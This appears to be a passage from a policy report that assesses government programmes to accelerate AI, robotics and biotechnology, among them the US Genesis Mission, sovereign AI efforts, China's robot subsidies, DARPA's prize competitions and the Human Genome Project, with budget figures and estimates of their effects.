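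*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of the Genesis order, also invokes the Manhattan Project, but its aim is to speed up science. The government plans to use its large collection of scientific data to train models for particular fields, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Department of Energy leads the work because it already runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to get a platform working for one of them. The order provided no money, and most of the work depends on funding that Congress approves.

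The US Department of Energy named 26 challenges for its Genesis Mission in February 2026, including fusion energy, critical minerals and automated laboratories, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*. It then invited research teams to apply for $293 million. On 22 July it chose 278 projects worth $250 million, most of them for small teams. One nuclear energy project was awarded $60 million of this over three years, so the other 277 average less than $700,000 each.

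In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). With one, the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer simulation of its experimental fusion machine. With another, the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to provide more training data for models.

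The department showed the platform in a pre-recorded video at a summit in July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that users sign in once, pick an AI model and connect it to laboratory data and simulation tools. This could save researchers a lot of time, because they would not have to negotiate access to each system separately. But the order's deadline for an initial working version was 21 August, and the video is weak evidence that the department met it.

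The awards are too new to have produced much science. The official goal is to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the United States spends on research and development. That requires growth of about 7.2 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues found research productivity in semiconductors falling at almost that rate. "Impact" is also hard to measure. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Darío Gil, who directs the mission, and two laboratory directors declined to define success by any single result.

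The order requires a yearly report on scientific advances, publications and prototypes. Counting these will not show what the same scientists would have done without Genesis. The department could find out, because it received more than 5,000 proposals and funded fewer than 6 per cent of them. If it kept the reviewers' scores, economists could repeat the comparison Howell made for the department's grants to small firms.

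### How much of the money is new

On the day of the July summit, the White House announced a much larger figure, more than $5 billion. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies. These include datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so the $5 billion is not a cash budget.

Much of the money is not additional either. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. If an agency cancels a biology grant to pay for a project that uses AI, Genesis grows without any increase in public research. This speeds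 up science only if the AI project is better than the one it replaces. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

Gil says the mission has too little money. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that Congress had not passed a final budget by late November, so the department was still operating at 2026 funding levels.

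Companies and other partners have pledged a further $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help, up from the $800 million that the Department of Energy (2026) announced in July. These gifts cost a company with spare capacity less than their advertised value, and the company may gain future customers among the scientists. The help could still be very useful to a laboratory that could not otherwise afford the best models.

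### Permits, chip grants and shares in companies

The wider American policy relies more on changing rules than on spending. The administration's AI Action Plan has three parts: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The executive orders listed in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* include two from July 2025, one on faster federal permits for data centres and one on exports of American AI systems.

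Chips are the main exception. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories in the United States. The Trump administration kept the programme but turned some grants into share purchases. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, counts thirty deals since January 2025 in which the government has announced direct stakes in companies. The deals are worth $26.7 billion in total and include a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel.

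The total overstates how much new support the companies received. The government's $8.9 billion Intel stake was in effect a converted CHIPS Act grant, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. Intel would have received much of the money anyway, without giving up any shares.

By May 2026 the stake was worth about $36 billion, The Next Web's *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* reports. That is an excellent return for taxpayers if the government can sell at that price, but it does not show that better chips came sooner. Intel began mass-producing chips with its newest process, 18A, in January 2026, only months after the government bought in, but it had been developing that process for years.

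The government also gave up some control over what it got for its money. According to Fortune (2026), the deal removed the government's rights to reclaim money or share in profits under an earlier $2.2 billion Intel grant. A grant can require a company to finish a factory by a certain date, but a shareholder with a tenth of the votes has to persuade other shareholders. The Daily Wire reports that Intel shareholders have also sued, arguing that the CHIPS Act does not allow the government to take shares.

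### Sovereign AI

Most other governments want sovereign AI, meaning models or computing capacity that a state controls or can rely on without foreign permission. A country can achieve this with a model that is a year behind the best American ones. Such a model makes the country less vulnerable to being cut off by foreign suppliers, even if it does nothing to bring transformative AI sooner.

Japan has put the most public money into a single domestic developer. Noetra, a consortium that includes SoftBank and Sony, will build a national model focused on robots and other machines. The government may provide up to ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) over five years, depending on results, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026). The number of companies investing in Noetra should rise to 44.

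The design avoids two faults of the Fifth Generation project, because companies are risking their own money and yearly reviews let officials change course. But officials may not be willing to stop paying a consortium of the country's best-known companies.

South Korea is running a competition to build national AI models. It chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to eliminate them in stages until two remained. It has also set up a growth fund of 150 trillion won over five years for AI, chips and other industries, half from state-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors.

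The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Britain has allocated £1.6 billion to AI research over four years through its national research funder. India's government subsidises AI chip rental for start-ups and researchers. The Gulf states use state-owned investment companies, such as MGX in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to build data centres and buy stakes in foreign AI companies.

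| Programme | Public money per year | Legal form | Recipients | Milestones | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Genesis Mission | $468 million in the Senate's draft for 2027 | Executive order, grants | 297 research projects | First working platform by August 2026 | $409 million in awards, platform shown on video |
| Japan: Noetra | Up to ¥200 billion ($1.2 billion) | Private consortium with state funding | SoftBank, Sony and others | Yearly reviews | Consortium formed, model still to come (July 2026) |
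| South Korea: competition and growth fund | About 15 trillion won ($10 billion) in state-backed investment | Contest, public–private fund | Model developers, chip and AI firms | Elimination rounds | First models built, two teams out (January 2026) |
| EU: gigafactories | No yearly sum; a planned €20 billion fund | Public–private partnerships | Groups that build data centres | Up to five sites | No construction (June 2026) |
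| UK: research allocation | £400 million | Research funder's budget | Mostly universities and institutes | Set grant by grant | Four-year period began in 2026 |
| India: AI mission | About ₹2,100 crore ($240 million) | Government programme | Start-ups, researchers | 10,000 chips | Over 38,000 chips on offer (late 2025) |
| Gulf: MGX, Humain | Varies with each deal | State-owned companies | Data centres, foreign AI firms | Set deal by deal | Stakes in foreign developers, sites under construction |

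The sums in the second column are budgets, ceilings or pledges, and actual spending may be much lower. They are also hard to compare, because South Korea expects to get back much of the money in its fund, whereas British research grants are not repaid. Larger announcements are even harder to interpret. In June Japan announced a 14-year strategy worth ¥370 trillion, but the figure combines public and private investment across 17 sectors, and companies would have made some of those investments anyway.

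India's government reached almost four times its goal of 10,000 chips, largely by signing up private cloud companies that own the chips. Some of those chips would have been in India anyway, so the programme added fewer than the total. The subsidy's clearest effect is on who can afford to use them.

### How good are the models?

So far there are few state-backed models to test. The EU is paying for computing capacity, Genesis gives scientists access to models that companies have already built, and Noetra was only starting work in July.

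South Korea is the best case to study because its government tests teams' models before renewing their support. In the first round, in January 2026, it eliminated two of the five teams. One was Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used a component trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. The government was therefore testing for independence as well as quality. These aims can conflict because reusing a good foreign component is often the quickest way to improve a model.

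LG's entry, K-EXAONE, advanced. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it seventh among the world's open-weight models that month, well behind the best closed models. That is a respectable result for a catch-up programme, but the state deserves only part of the credit because LG had been building its own models for years before the competition began.

### What these budgets can buy

The Senate's $468 million for Genesis equals less than six hours of the four big technology companies' capital spending this year, and is slightly less than the cost of one training run like Grok 4's. This comparison matters less for Genesis than for the other programmes. Its public money is less likely to replace private money, because private companies have little reason to clean up decades of government data on nuclear physics or rare diseases.

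The comparison matters a good deal for Noetra. If Japan pays the full amount, $1.2 billion a year could cover two runs the size of Grok 4's and leave about $240 million for everything else. But if frontier training costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a single run in mid-2028 will cost:

$490 million × 2.4³ ≈ $6.8 billion

That is more than Noetra's whole five-year public budget.

The result is similar if Noetra rents chips. According to figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt data centre full of recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. Noetra's yearly public money would rent such a site for about six months, or somewhat longer with the discounts large customers get. Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana is about ten times as large as that 100-megawatt site.

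Matching a frontier model later costs much less than building it first. If algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a developer who knows the latest methods can reach Grok 4's level for about $140 million after one year and $40 million after two. A medium-sized country can afford to stay a year or two behind if the methods spread. It would still depend on foreign research, but it could run the finished model without foreign permission.

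Japan may get more for its money by concentrating on robots, because leading AI companies have so far spent less on them than on language models, and Japanese manufacturers have useful data. For ordinary office work, a government could rent the best foreign models for far less than it would spend building its own, but it would remain dependent on foreign developers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that even a model running in a local data centre falls behind unless its foreign developer keeps updating it.

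### The case for speed over subsidy

Phillips-Robins and colleagues base their advice against subsidies on a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. They estimated how much various changes would reduce its value to the owner. In the United States, where the centre is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, the losses were:

| Change | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|
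| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers from Taiwan, 60 per cent of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |

Electricity matters less than many people expect because chips cost so much more. In the main version of the model, electricity costs less than 5 per cent of revenue. Land and construction labour matter little for the same reason, and chips cost about the same everywhere.

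The model assumes that the data centre runs for twelve years, replaces its chips every four and keeps them 70 per cent busy. A new chip rents for $10 an hour, and the price falls as the chip ages. The model gives equal weight to a case in which the owner starts with gas turbines on site and one in which the owner waits for the grid. It discounts future income at about 6 per cent a year, the assumed cost of capital.

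That last assumption produces most of the main result. If a project worth $10 billion simply happens a year later, at 6 per cent it loses:

$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $566 million

This is almost exactly the model's $550 million. If the cost of capital were 3 per cent and the project were still worth $10 billion, a year's delay would cost only about $290 million. The finding therefore depends mostly on the size of the project and the return its investors require. The model may also understate the cost to an AI developer, which could lose customers to a rival that opened first.

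The results for shorter delays are less reliable. On these figures, four three-month delays would cost $712 million, more than a single one-year delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that the model counts cash by the year, so a small delay can push a large chip purchase into the next year and distort the result.

Speed matters more than the other factors that governments control, but revenue can have a larger effect. If revenue were 5 per cent higher, the data centre would be worth 8.5 per cent more, a bigger change than a year's delay causes. A large enough subsidy can also make up for a delay. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save the owner of an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year sooner. But taxpayers bear the cost of the tax holiday, whereas a faster permit costs the government very little.

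Some countries could get from project approval to running chips much faster. This takes about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States, but 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second place among the ten countries. The UAE's first place does not account for the war with Iran, which struck two Amazon data centres there in March 2026. If the war delayed building by six months and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall slightly behind the United States.

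The EU's gigafactories show how slow a public project can be. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but by June 2026 it had still not issued its formal call for proposals. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by December, as many as one gigafactory is supposed to have.

All this is stronger evidence about where companies will build than about when transformative AI will arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to gain ground relative to other countries, not a faster build-up overall. If chips are scarce, a quicker permit in Germany may only move chips there from Texas. Faster permits speed up AI worldwide when finished chips would otherwise sit unused for lack of electricity, and Microsoft's chief executive has said power was his company's biggest problem.

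### How governments slow AI down

Governments cause many of these delays. New American power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. One South Korean transmission line, due in 2019, is eight years behind schedule. Texas connects new power sources in two to three years, compared with five to seven on most other American grids, because it lets them start before every grid upgrade is finished and reduces their output when lines are full.

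Some delays have good reasons, since a review may catch pollution or protect other customers from higher bills. Google's planned gas plant for a Texas data centre could emit more carbon dioxide each year than San Francisco. Public opposition is growing, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed laws to block new data centres. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think is unlikely to pass.

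A government can help AI development with some policies while hindering it with others. The Trump administration has tried to speed up permits, but a 20 per cent tariff on servers would cost a data centre's owner about as much as opening three months late. It is also promoting AI in science while overall research funding falls. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in National Science Foundation grants that the government had held up. Fieldhouse and Mertens found long lags, so much of the harm from lost research might not appear until the 2030s.

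Safety rules could slow frontier AI development more directly. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it will slow development only if a company's own board or auditor persuades it to wait.

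Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The accord's vocabulary has spread faster than companies have visibly changed how they work. In July the Energy Department was still calling the Genesis projects "AI-driven" in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). By 8 October it was calling the same kind of research "Super Intelligence".

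A binding version could greatly affect timing. If auditors held up every leading developer's next model by three months, the delay would slightly exceed the 2.5 months that an extra $244 billion a year might save. The delay could still be worthwhile, and it might save time overall if it prevented an accident that would have led governments to stop the work for much longer. If only one country adopted the rule, it would mostly help developers elsewhere catch up.

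## The record of state programmes in robotics

A robot needs motors, gears and sensors as well as good software, a factory to assemble it, and customers willing to buy it before it works very well. A shortage of any of these can delay progress, so a state can help in more ways than it can with a language model.

Training data is one of the hardest things to get in robotics. Developers trained language models largely on text from the internet, but no comparable store of data exists on how to move and handle objects. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li et al., 2026) explains that companies have to collect this data from working robots or from similar machines, such as cars full of sensors. This can lead to a deadlock in which few people buy robots because they are not useful yet, and robots do not become useful because too few are in use to collect the data. A government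 can break this deadlock by buying robots early.

The price of parts also matters. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States, because suppliers of motors, sensors and batteries are close by. Those suppliers also serve makers of electronics and electric cars, so support for those industries may have made robots cheaper.

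### China's industrial robots

Made in China 2025 called for Chinese firms to supply 70 per cent of the industrial robots sold in China by 2025. Blaugher and colleagues found that their share rose from 18 per cent in 2015 to about 52 per cent in the first three quarters of 2024. The goal for key components was also 70 per cent, but Chinese makers supplied only about 30 per cent.

The plan also called for one or two Chinese companies among the world's five largest robot makers. China met this goal because Midea, a Chinese conglomerate, bought the German robot maker Kuka in 2016. Kuka has 11.5 per cent of the world market, while Estun, Siasun and EFORT, the main makers founded in China, each have less than 2 per cent by value. The purchase gave a Chinese company control of existing technology, which raised China's rank but did not in itself bring any new robot sooner.

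The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's worldwide association, has since published figures for 2025 in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 industrial robots that year, 59 per cent of the world total. Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of them, or 55 per cent, about 53,000 short of the 70 per cent goal. Their share fell from 57 per cent in 2024, moving further from the goal in the plan's last year.

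That fall seems to reflect foreign suppliers winning some customers back, not just a boom in car factories. Carmakers bought only 31 per cent of their robots from Chinese suppliers in 2024, and they installed 38 per cent more robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). But installations grew even faster in the metal and machinery industry, where Chinese suppliers had 85 per cent of the market, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. If Chinese suppliers had kept their 2024 shares in cars, electronics and metal and machinery, and sold the same number elsewhere, their sales would have risen by about 35,000 robots, instead of about 25,000.

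Installations are the best of these figures for judging adoption, because a factory benefits from a robot whoever made it. The domestic share shows how much of the market Chinese companies have taken, but they can sell many robots without being able to make the most difficult parts. China makes 80 to 90 per cent of its mid-range components, but it still imports about half of its advanced sensors, 70 per cent of its actuators (the devices that move a robot's joints) and 90 per cent of its ball screws, which turn rotation into precise straight-line movement.

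State priorities may have made the problem with parts worse. Blaugher and colleagues report that local governments shifted their attention from computer-controlled machine tools to robotics. Subsidies for machine tools began to disappear, and some toolmakers went bankrupt. Ball screws are hard to make well without good machine tools.

Whether China has reached another of its targets depends on how manufacturing workers are counted. In 2021 the government set a goal of 500 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers by 2025. *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?* (Ma, 2024) gives an IFR figure of 392 for 2022, but The Robot Report gives a more recent figure of only 166. The number of robots had risen between the two, reaching just over 2 million in 2024 according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Given the number of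 robots, the older figure implies about 38 million workers and the newer one about 122 million. China had already passed its target in 2024 if the smaller workforce is used, but was only a third of the way there if the larger one is.

### What the strategy added

IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's national robotics strategy with the country's success in modernising its industry. But the market was already growing very fast before Made in China 2025. Annual installations grew by about 36 per cent a year from 2010 to 2015, according to figures in Ma's paper, and China was already the world's largest buyer in 2015. Growth over the next ten years was about 18 per cent a year, based on the same figures and IFR's latest count.

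The slowdown does not show that the strategy failed, because growth usually slows as a market gets bigger and some local support was older than the plan. In 2014, for example, Guangzhou began paying 20 per cent of the price of locally made robots. But factories clearly had other reasons to automate. Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* that rising minimum wages affected firms' use of robots between 2001 and 2012, when China imported more than 80 per cent of its robots. An ageing workforce has since added to the pressure to automate.

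Ma's own study provides better evidence about cause and effect. It covers 244 city policies that subsidised buyers of industrial robots, usually with better terms for locally made ones. Ma compared the changes in cities after they introduced a subsidy with the changes in a weighted mix of other cities that had followed a similar path until then. Applications for robot patents rose by 13.6 per cent and the number of robot makers by 29.5 per cent.

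Ma had no city-level count of robots in use, so these results show growth in the robot industry and only suggest that factories used more robots. Some of the new makers may also have moved from other cities or registered as robot companies to qualify for support, and either would make the national gain smaller.

The subsidies also reduced the number of new manufacturing firms by about 14 per cent. Ma argues that large firms gain more from a nominally equal subsidy because they can borrow more cheaply. They automate, cut their costs and leave less room for newcomers. In Ma's model of Chinese industry, a 20 per cent subsidy raises demand for robots by 65 per cent and output by 1.2 per cent, but lowers total factor productivity by 2.4 per cent. Subsidies of up to 10 per cent make people slightly better off on the whole, but subsidies above 20 per cent make them worse off.

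The 65 per cent figure is a model's prediction, but making robots cheaper plausibly leads factories to buy more. The case that Chinese policy sped up adoption is therefore fairly good, although nobody has a reliable estimate of how many years it saved.

### The turn to humanoids

China's government has shifted much of its attention to humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people and might work in places designed for them. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Leap into Robotics for Industry*, officials aimed for mass production by 2025 and world leadership by 2027. Blaugher and colleagues think humanoids might let China leap past the industrial robots for which it still depends on foreign technology.

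Beijing and Guangzhou have each set up a 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) fund for robotics. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Chinese governments allocated more than $20 billion to the robotics industry in late 2024 and early 2025, including loans and tax credits. They also mention a $137 billion fund for AI and robotics start-ups. This appears to be the national venture capital fund, with $137 billion being the size officials hope it will reach.

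The state is also a customer. In 2025, China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, bought $17 million worth of humanoid robots from Unitree, AgiBot and other Chinese makers, a sum equal to roughly a tenth of AgiBot's revenue that year. China Mobile also owns part of Unitree, so its order is weak evidence that an independent buyer would pay that price for the robots.

A state-backed innovation centre also encourages companies to pool the data they use to train robots. This could advance the technology more than another factory subsidy, because every company can use the same data. But companies have good reason to keep their best data to themselves, and data from one robot may be less useful for another with different hands or joints.

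In November 2025 China's economic planning agency warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. Bloomberg's *China Warns of Bubble Risks in Booming Humanoid Robots Arena* (2025) reports that more than 150 companies were making very similar robots, and that the agency worried these would squeeze out real research. Goldman Sachs had warned that companies were expanding production without actual orders, according to SpaceDaily's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025).

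Almost a year later, China still had more than 140 humanoid robot makers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. There could still be a bubble among the weaker companies, even though the leaders were doing well. Unitree's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 56 per cent higher than a year earlier, and it made a profit of 387 million yuan.

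### Robots shipped and work done

Nobody has a reliable count of humanoids. These are four estimates for the first half of 2026:

| Who counted | Whose robots | Number shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, a research firm | All makers worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | All makers worldwide | Over 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry group | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
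| Committee of 100, another Chinese industry group | Chinese makers | Over 40,000 |

The first three counts come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and the last from Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The research firms have less reason to exaggerate than the Chinese industry groups. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also warn that start-ups may be tempted to inflate their sales because they like to advertise orders from large customers, and that buyers may overstate their purchases to collect subsidies. By any of these counts, however, shipments have grown several-fold in a year and most of the robots are Chinese.

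Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China* reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, whose company LinkerBot makes robotic hands, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand did real jobs. The others were mainly for entertainment. 1001rss' *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations* cites Counterpoint data in which the main uses were data collection and research. The accounts differ on the robots' main use, but neither says it was ordinary factory work.

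The Committee of 100 cites the shipment figure as evidence that humanoids have moved beyond small trials into routine use. Trials on real production lines are better evidence. In one, eight AgiBot robots loaded and sorted devices at a tablet factory around the clock for six days. That is 1,152 robot-hours, or about seven months of full-time work for one person if the robots were as fast as people. The test is promising, but a factory owner would also want to know how often people had to intervene, because many humanoid demonstrations still rely on a person controlling the robot remotely.

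The evidence on cheaper hardware is somewhat better. Xataka reports an estimate that Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost almost three times as much to make without Chinese parts. Bank of America expects the cost of parts for an average Chinese humanoid to fall by half, to less than $17,000, by the end of the decade.

AgiBot's accounts do not yet show a similar fall in prices. It shipped just over 5,100 humanoids in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), and its revenue for the year was 1.05 billion yuan. In the first half of 2026 it shipped 9,700 and took in almost 2 billion yuan in revenue. Revenue per robot was about 206,000 yuan (roughly $31,000) in both periods. This is only a rough guide to price, because the company also sells services and its mix of models may have changed.

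### Japan, South Korea and the United States

Japan wants about 10 million AI-equipped robots in use by 2040, across 18 fields that now include restaurants, food manufacturing and medicine, Khaleej Times reports. That is twice the number of industrial robots now working worldwide. Japan would need to add more than 700,000 a year, about 20 times the number of industrial robots it installed in 2025. But the target also covers many other kinds of robot, some of which could be much simpler and cheaper than a factory arm. Japan could therefore reach 10 million without any robot that can do a wide range of jobs.

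South Korea has 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, more than any other country. Its government has promoted robotics under a special law since 2008, and in 2024 it set a goal of a million robots in use by 2030. In 2025 it brought companies and universities together in a "K-Humanoid Alliance". But annual installations of industrial robots have stayed at around 31,000 since 2019. South Korean factories may have already automated most of the work that today's robots do well. If so, better robots would help more than another subsidy for buying them.

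The United States has relied on private companies and research grants, without a long-running national plan like China's. In 2025 the Association for Advancing Automation, the industry's main North American trade body, asked the government to adopt one. American installations still grew by 12 per cent that year, to about 38,500, while Japan's fell by 19 per cent. A single year's figures are weak evidence about either country's policy, because a few new car factories can change the total.

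In July 2026 the United States also banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and their parts on security grounds, according to *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. The ban protects American makers from cheap competitors but may make their own robots more expensive to build.

### DARPA's competitions

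DARPA, the American military research agency behind Strategic Computing, later tried a cheaper method. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert without a driver. Fifteen teams reached the final. DARPA did not award the prize, as the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, travelled only a little over seven miles.

DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005. This time 195 teams applied and 23 reached the final, and all but one of the finalists beat the previous year's best distance. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, and Stanford University won. For the 2007 contest, DARPA built a course with streets, traffic and road rules. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million first prize.

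Google hired leading members of both winning teams for the driverless car project it started in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020.

DARPA's third subject was rescue robots, after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 showed how little robots could do in a damaged building. In the 2015 final, robots from 23 teams faced eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall and climbing stairs. A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won by completing all eight in under 45 minutes. Human operators guided the robots, many of which fell over. No large market for humanoid rescue robots followed, but the American competition helped build the reputation of Rainbow Robotics, a Korean company that KAIST researchers had founded. Samsung later became its largest shareholder.

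DARPA paid $9 million in prizes across these contests, about half of what China Mobile spent on humanoids in one year. The full cost was much higher, because DARPA also gave some teams grants to prepare, and universities and sponsors spent their own money. The car races also built on earlier public research. Carnegie Mellon had worked on self-driving vehicles with Strategic Computing money in the 1980s, and in 1995 one of its cars steered itself most of the way across the United States while a person worked the pedals.

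University researchers would have continued their work without the races, but Google might have taken longer to find so many experienced engineers. The races therefore probably brought driverless taxis somewhat sooner, though a public service did not open until 13 years after the last race.

A prize suits a goal that judges can test without prescribing how to reach it. For a general-purpose robot, the test could be to tidy several unfamiliar kitchens with no remote control. This prize would reward useful work, whereas a production target rewards shipments. But a team that needs thousands of robots to collect data could not buy them on the chance of winning $2 million, so a prize would work best alongside public data or equipment.

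### Would a general-purpose robot come sooner?

Cheaper robot bodies do not help much if software is the obstacle. Suppose a good enough body will be ready in 2029 and good enough software in 2034. A programme that brings the body forward to 2027 saves no time unless developers can use the earlier robots to improve the software.

Deployed robots could speed progress in robotics by collecting data, and China's large number of robots gives it an advantage there. The size of that advantage depends on what the robots do. A humanoid that repeats the same dance at a theme park produces little data about opening cupboards or folding clothes. A few thousand robots in varied jobs could produce more useful data than 40,000 that mostly entertain people.

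So far there is no good evidence that any state programme has brought a general-purpose robot closer. Grant-Chapman and colleagues think China's leading companies are years away from full autonomy at best. IFR does not expect people to use humanoids widely as all-purpose helpers in factories or homes in the near or medium term. Its summary of China's latest five-year plan puts the commercialisation of humanoids towards 2030. Xataka reports that American companies still lead in the AI models that control robots.

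Chinese policy may still help those American developers indirectly, by making cheap robots available for experiments. The import ban weakens that effect in the United States, though researchers elsewhere can still buy the robots.

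## The record of state programmes in biotechnology

Robot developers still lack a large shared dataset to train on, but biologists have had several for decades, largely because governments paid for the research and pressed scientists to share the results. The best known came from the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA, about three billion chemical units called bases.

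### The Human Genome Project and its rival

*The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of how the Human Genome Project came to share its data, describes a 1990 plan to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years, finishing in 2005. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was to provide two dollars for every one from the Department of Energy. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of NIH that led the work, researchers at 20 universities and research centres in six countries did the sequencing.

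Many biologists feared that the Human Genome Project would take grants away from small laboratories. *Exuberant innovation* (Gisler, Sornette and Woodard, 2010) recounts that its price of $3 billion was a rough guess, which the biologist Walter Gilbert made in 1986 by pricing each base at a dollar. The money eventually paid for much more than sequencing human DNA, including work on the genomes of mice, flies and yeast, better sequencing methods, and research on ethics.

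In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and his new company, Celera, announced that they would sequence the human genome within three years. The public project then brought its deadline forward to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, but the public project continued and declared its sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan, although it covered only 92 per cent of the genome. Another group of scientists filled the last gaps in 2022.

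Gisler and colleagues argue that competition from Celera made the public project shorter and cheaper. The timing is consistent with this, since the project set its new deadline within months of Celera's launch. But sequencing methods were improving quickly, and the public project might have finished before 2005 without a rival, so Celera may have brought completion forward by less than two years.

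Celera's entry also makes it harder to say what the public money achieved. By 1998 a private company was willing to sequence the genome, so a draft would probably have appeared within a few years even if the government had stopped paying. But Celera combined its own data with the public project's, according to *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism*, and it used methods that had improved during eight years of public funding. Gilbert had tried to start a private genome company in 1987 but could not raise the money. The early public spending therefore probably brought the genome sequence forward by several years. After 1998, public money may have affected who could use the sequence more than when it appeared.

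### The $796 billion claim

Battelle (2011), a study by an American research organisation, estimated that the Human Genome Project and the activity that followed it generated $796 billion of economic output by 2010. Federal spending on the project was $3.8 billion, or $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars, so Battelle claimed a return of 141 to 1. President Obama cited the study in his 2013 State of the Union address.

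Battelle used an input-output model, which follows money from one business to the next. It starts with the sales of genomics companies and the spending of publicly funded laboratories, which came to $265 billion. It then adds $266 billion for their suppliers and another $266 billion for what all the employees spent. The $796 billion is the sum of these three amounts.

Economists raised several objections to Battelle's model. Drake reports in *What is the Human Genome Worth?* that Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University pointed out that it counts scientists' salaries as a benefit when they are a cost of the research. Paying the same scientists to do something useless would also have generated income for their landlords and grocers. The model also leaves out how the money would otherwise have been used. One of Battelle's researchers accepted that the money could have gone on tax cuts, but said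 the team was not trying to settle that question.

Attribution is a further problem. Julia Lane, an economist quoted in *Did the human genome project really have a trillion dollar impact?* (2013), said Battelle had credited the original investment with every economic activity that had any connection to the genome. Battelle's output figure includes the effects of federal genomics spending after 2003, but Battelle divided it by the cost of the original project alone to get the 141 to 1 ratio. Battelle put federal spending on the project and later genomics work at $12.8 billion in total. Using that total would reduce the ratio to 62 to 1, which would still give private investors no credit for the output.

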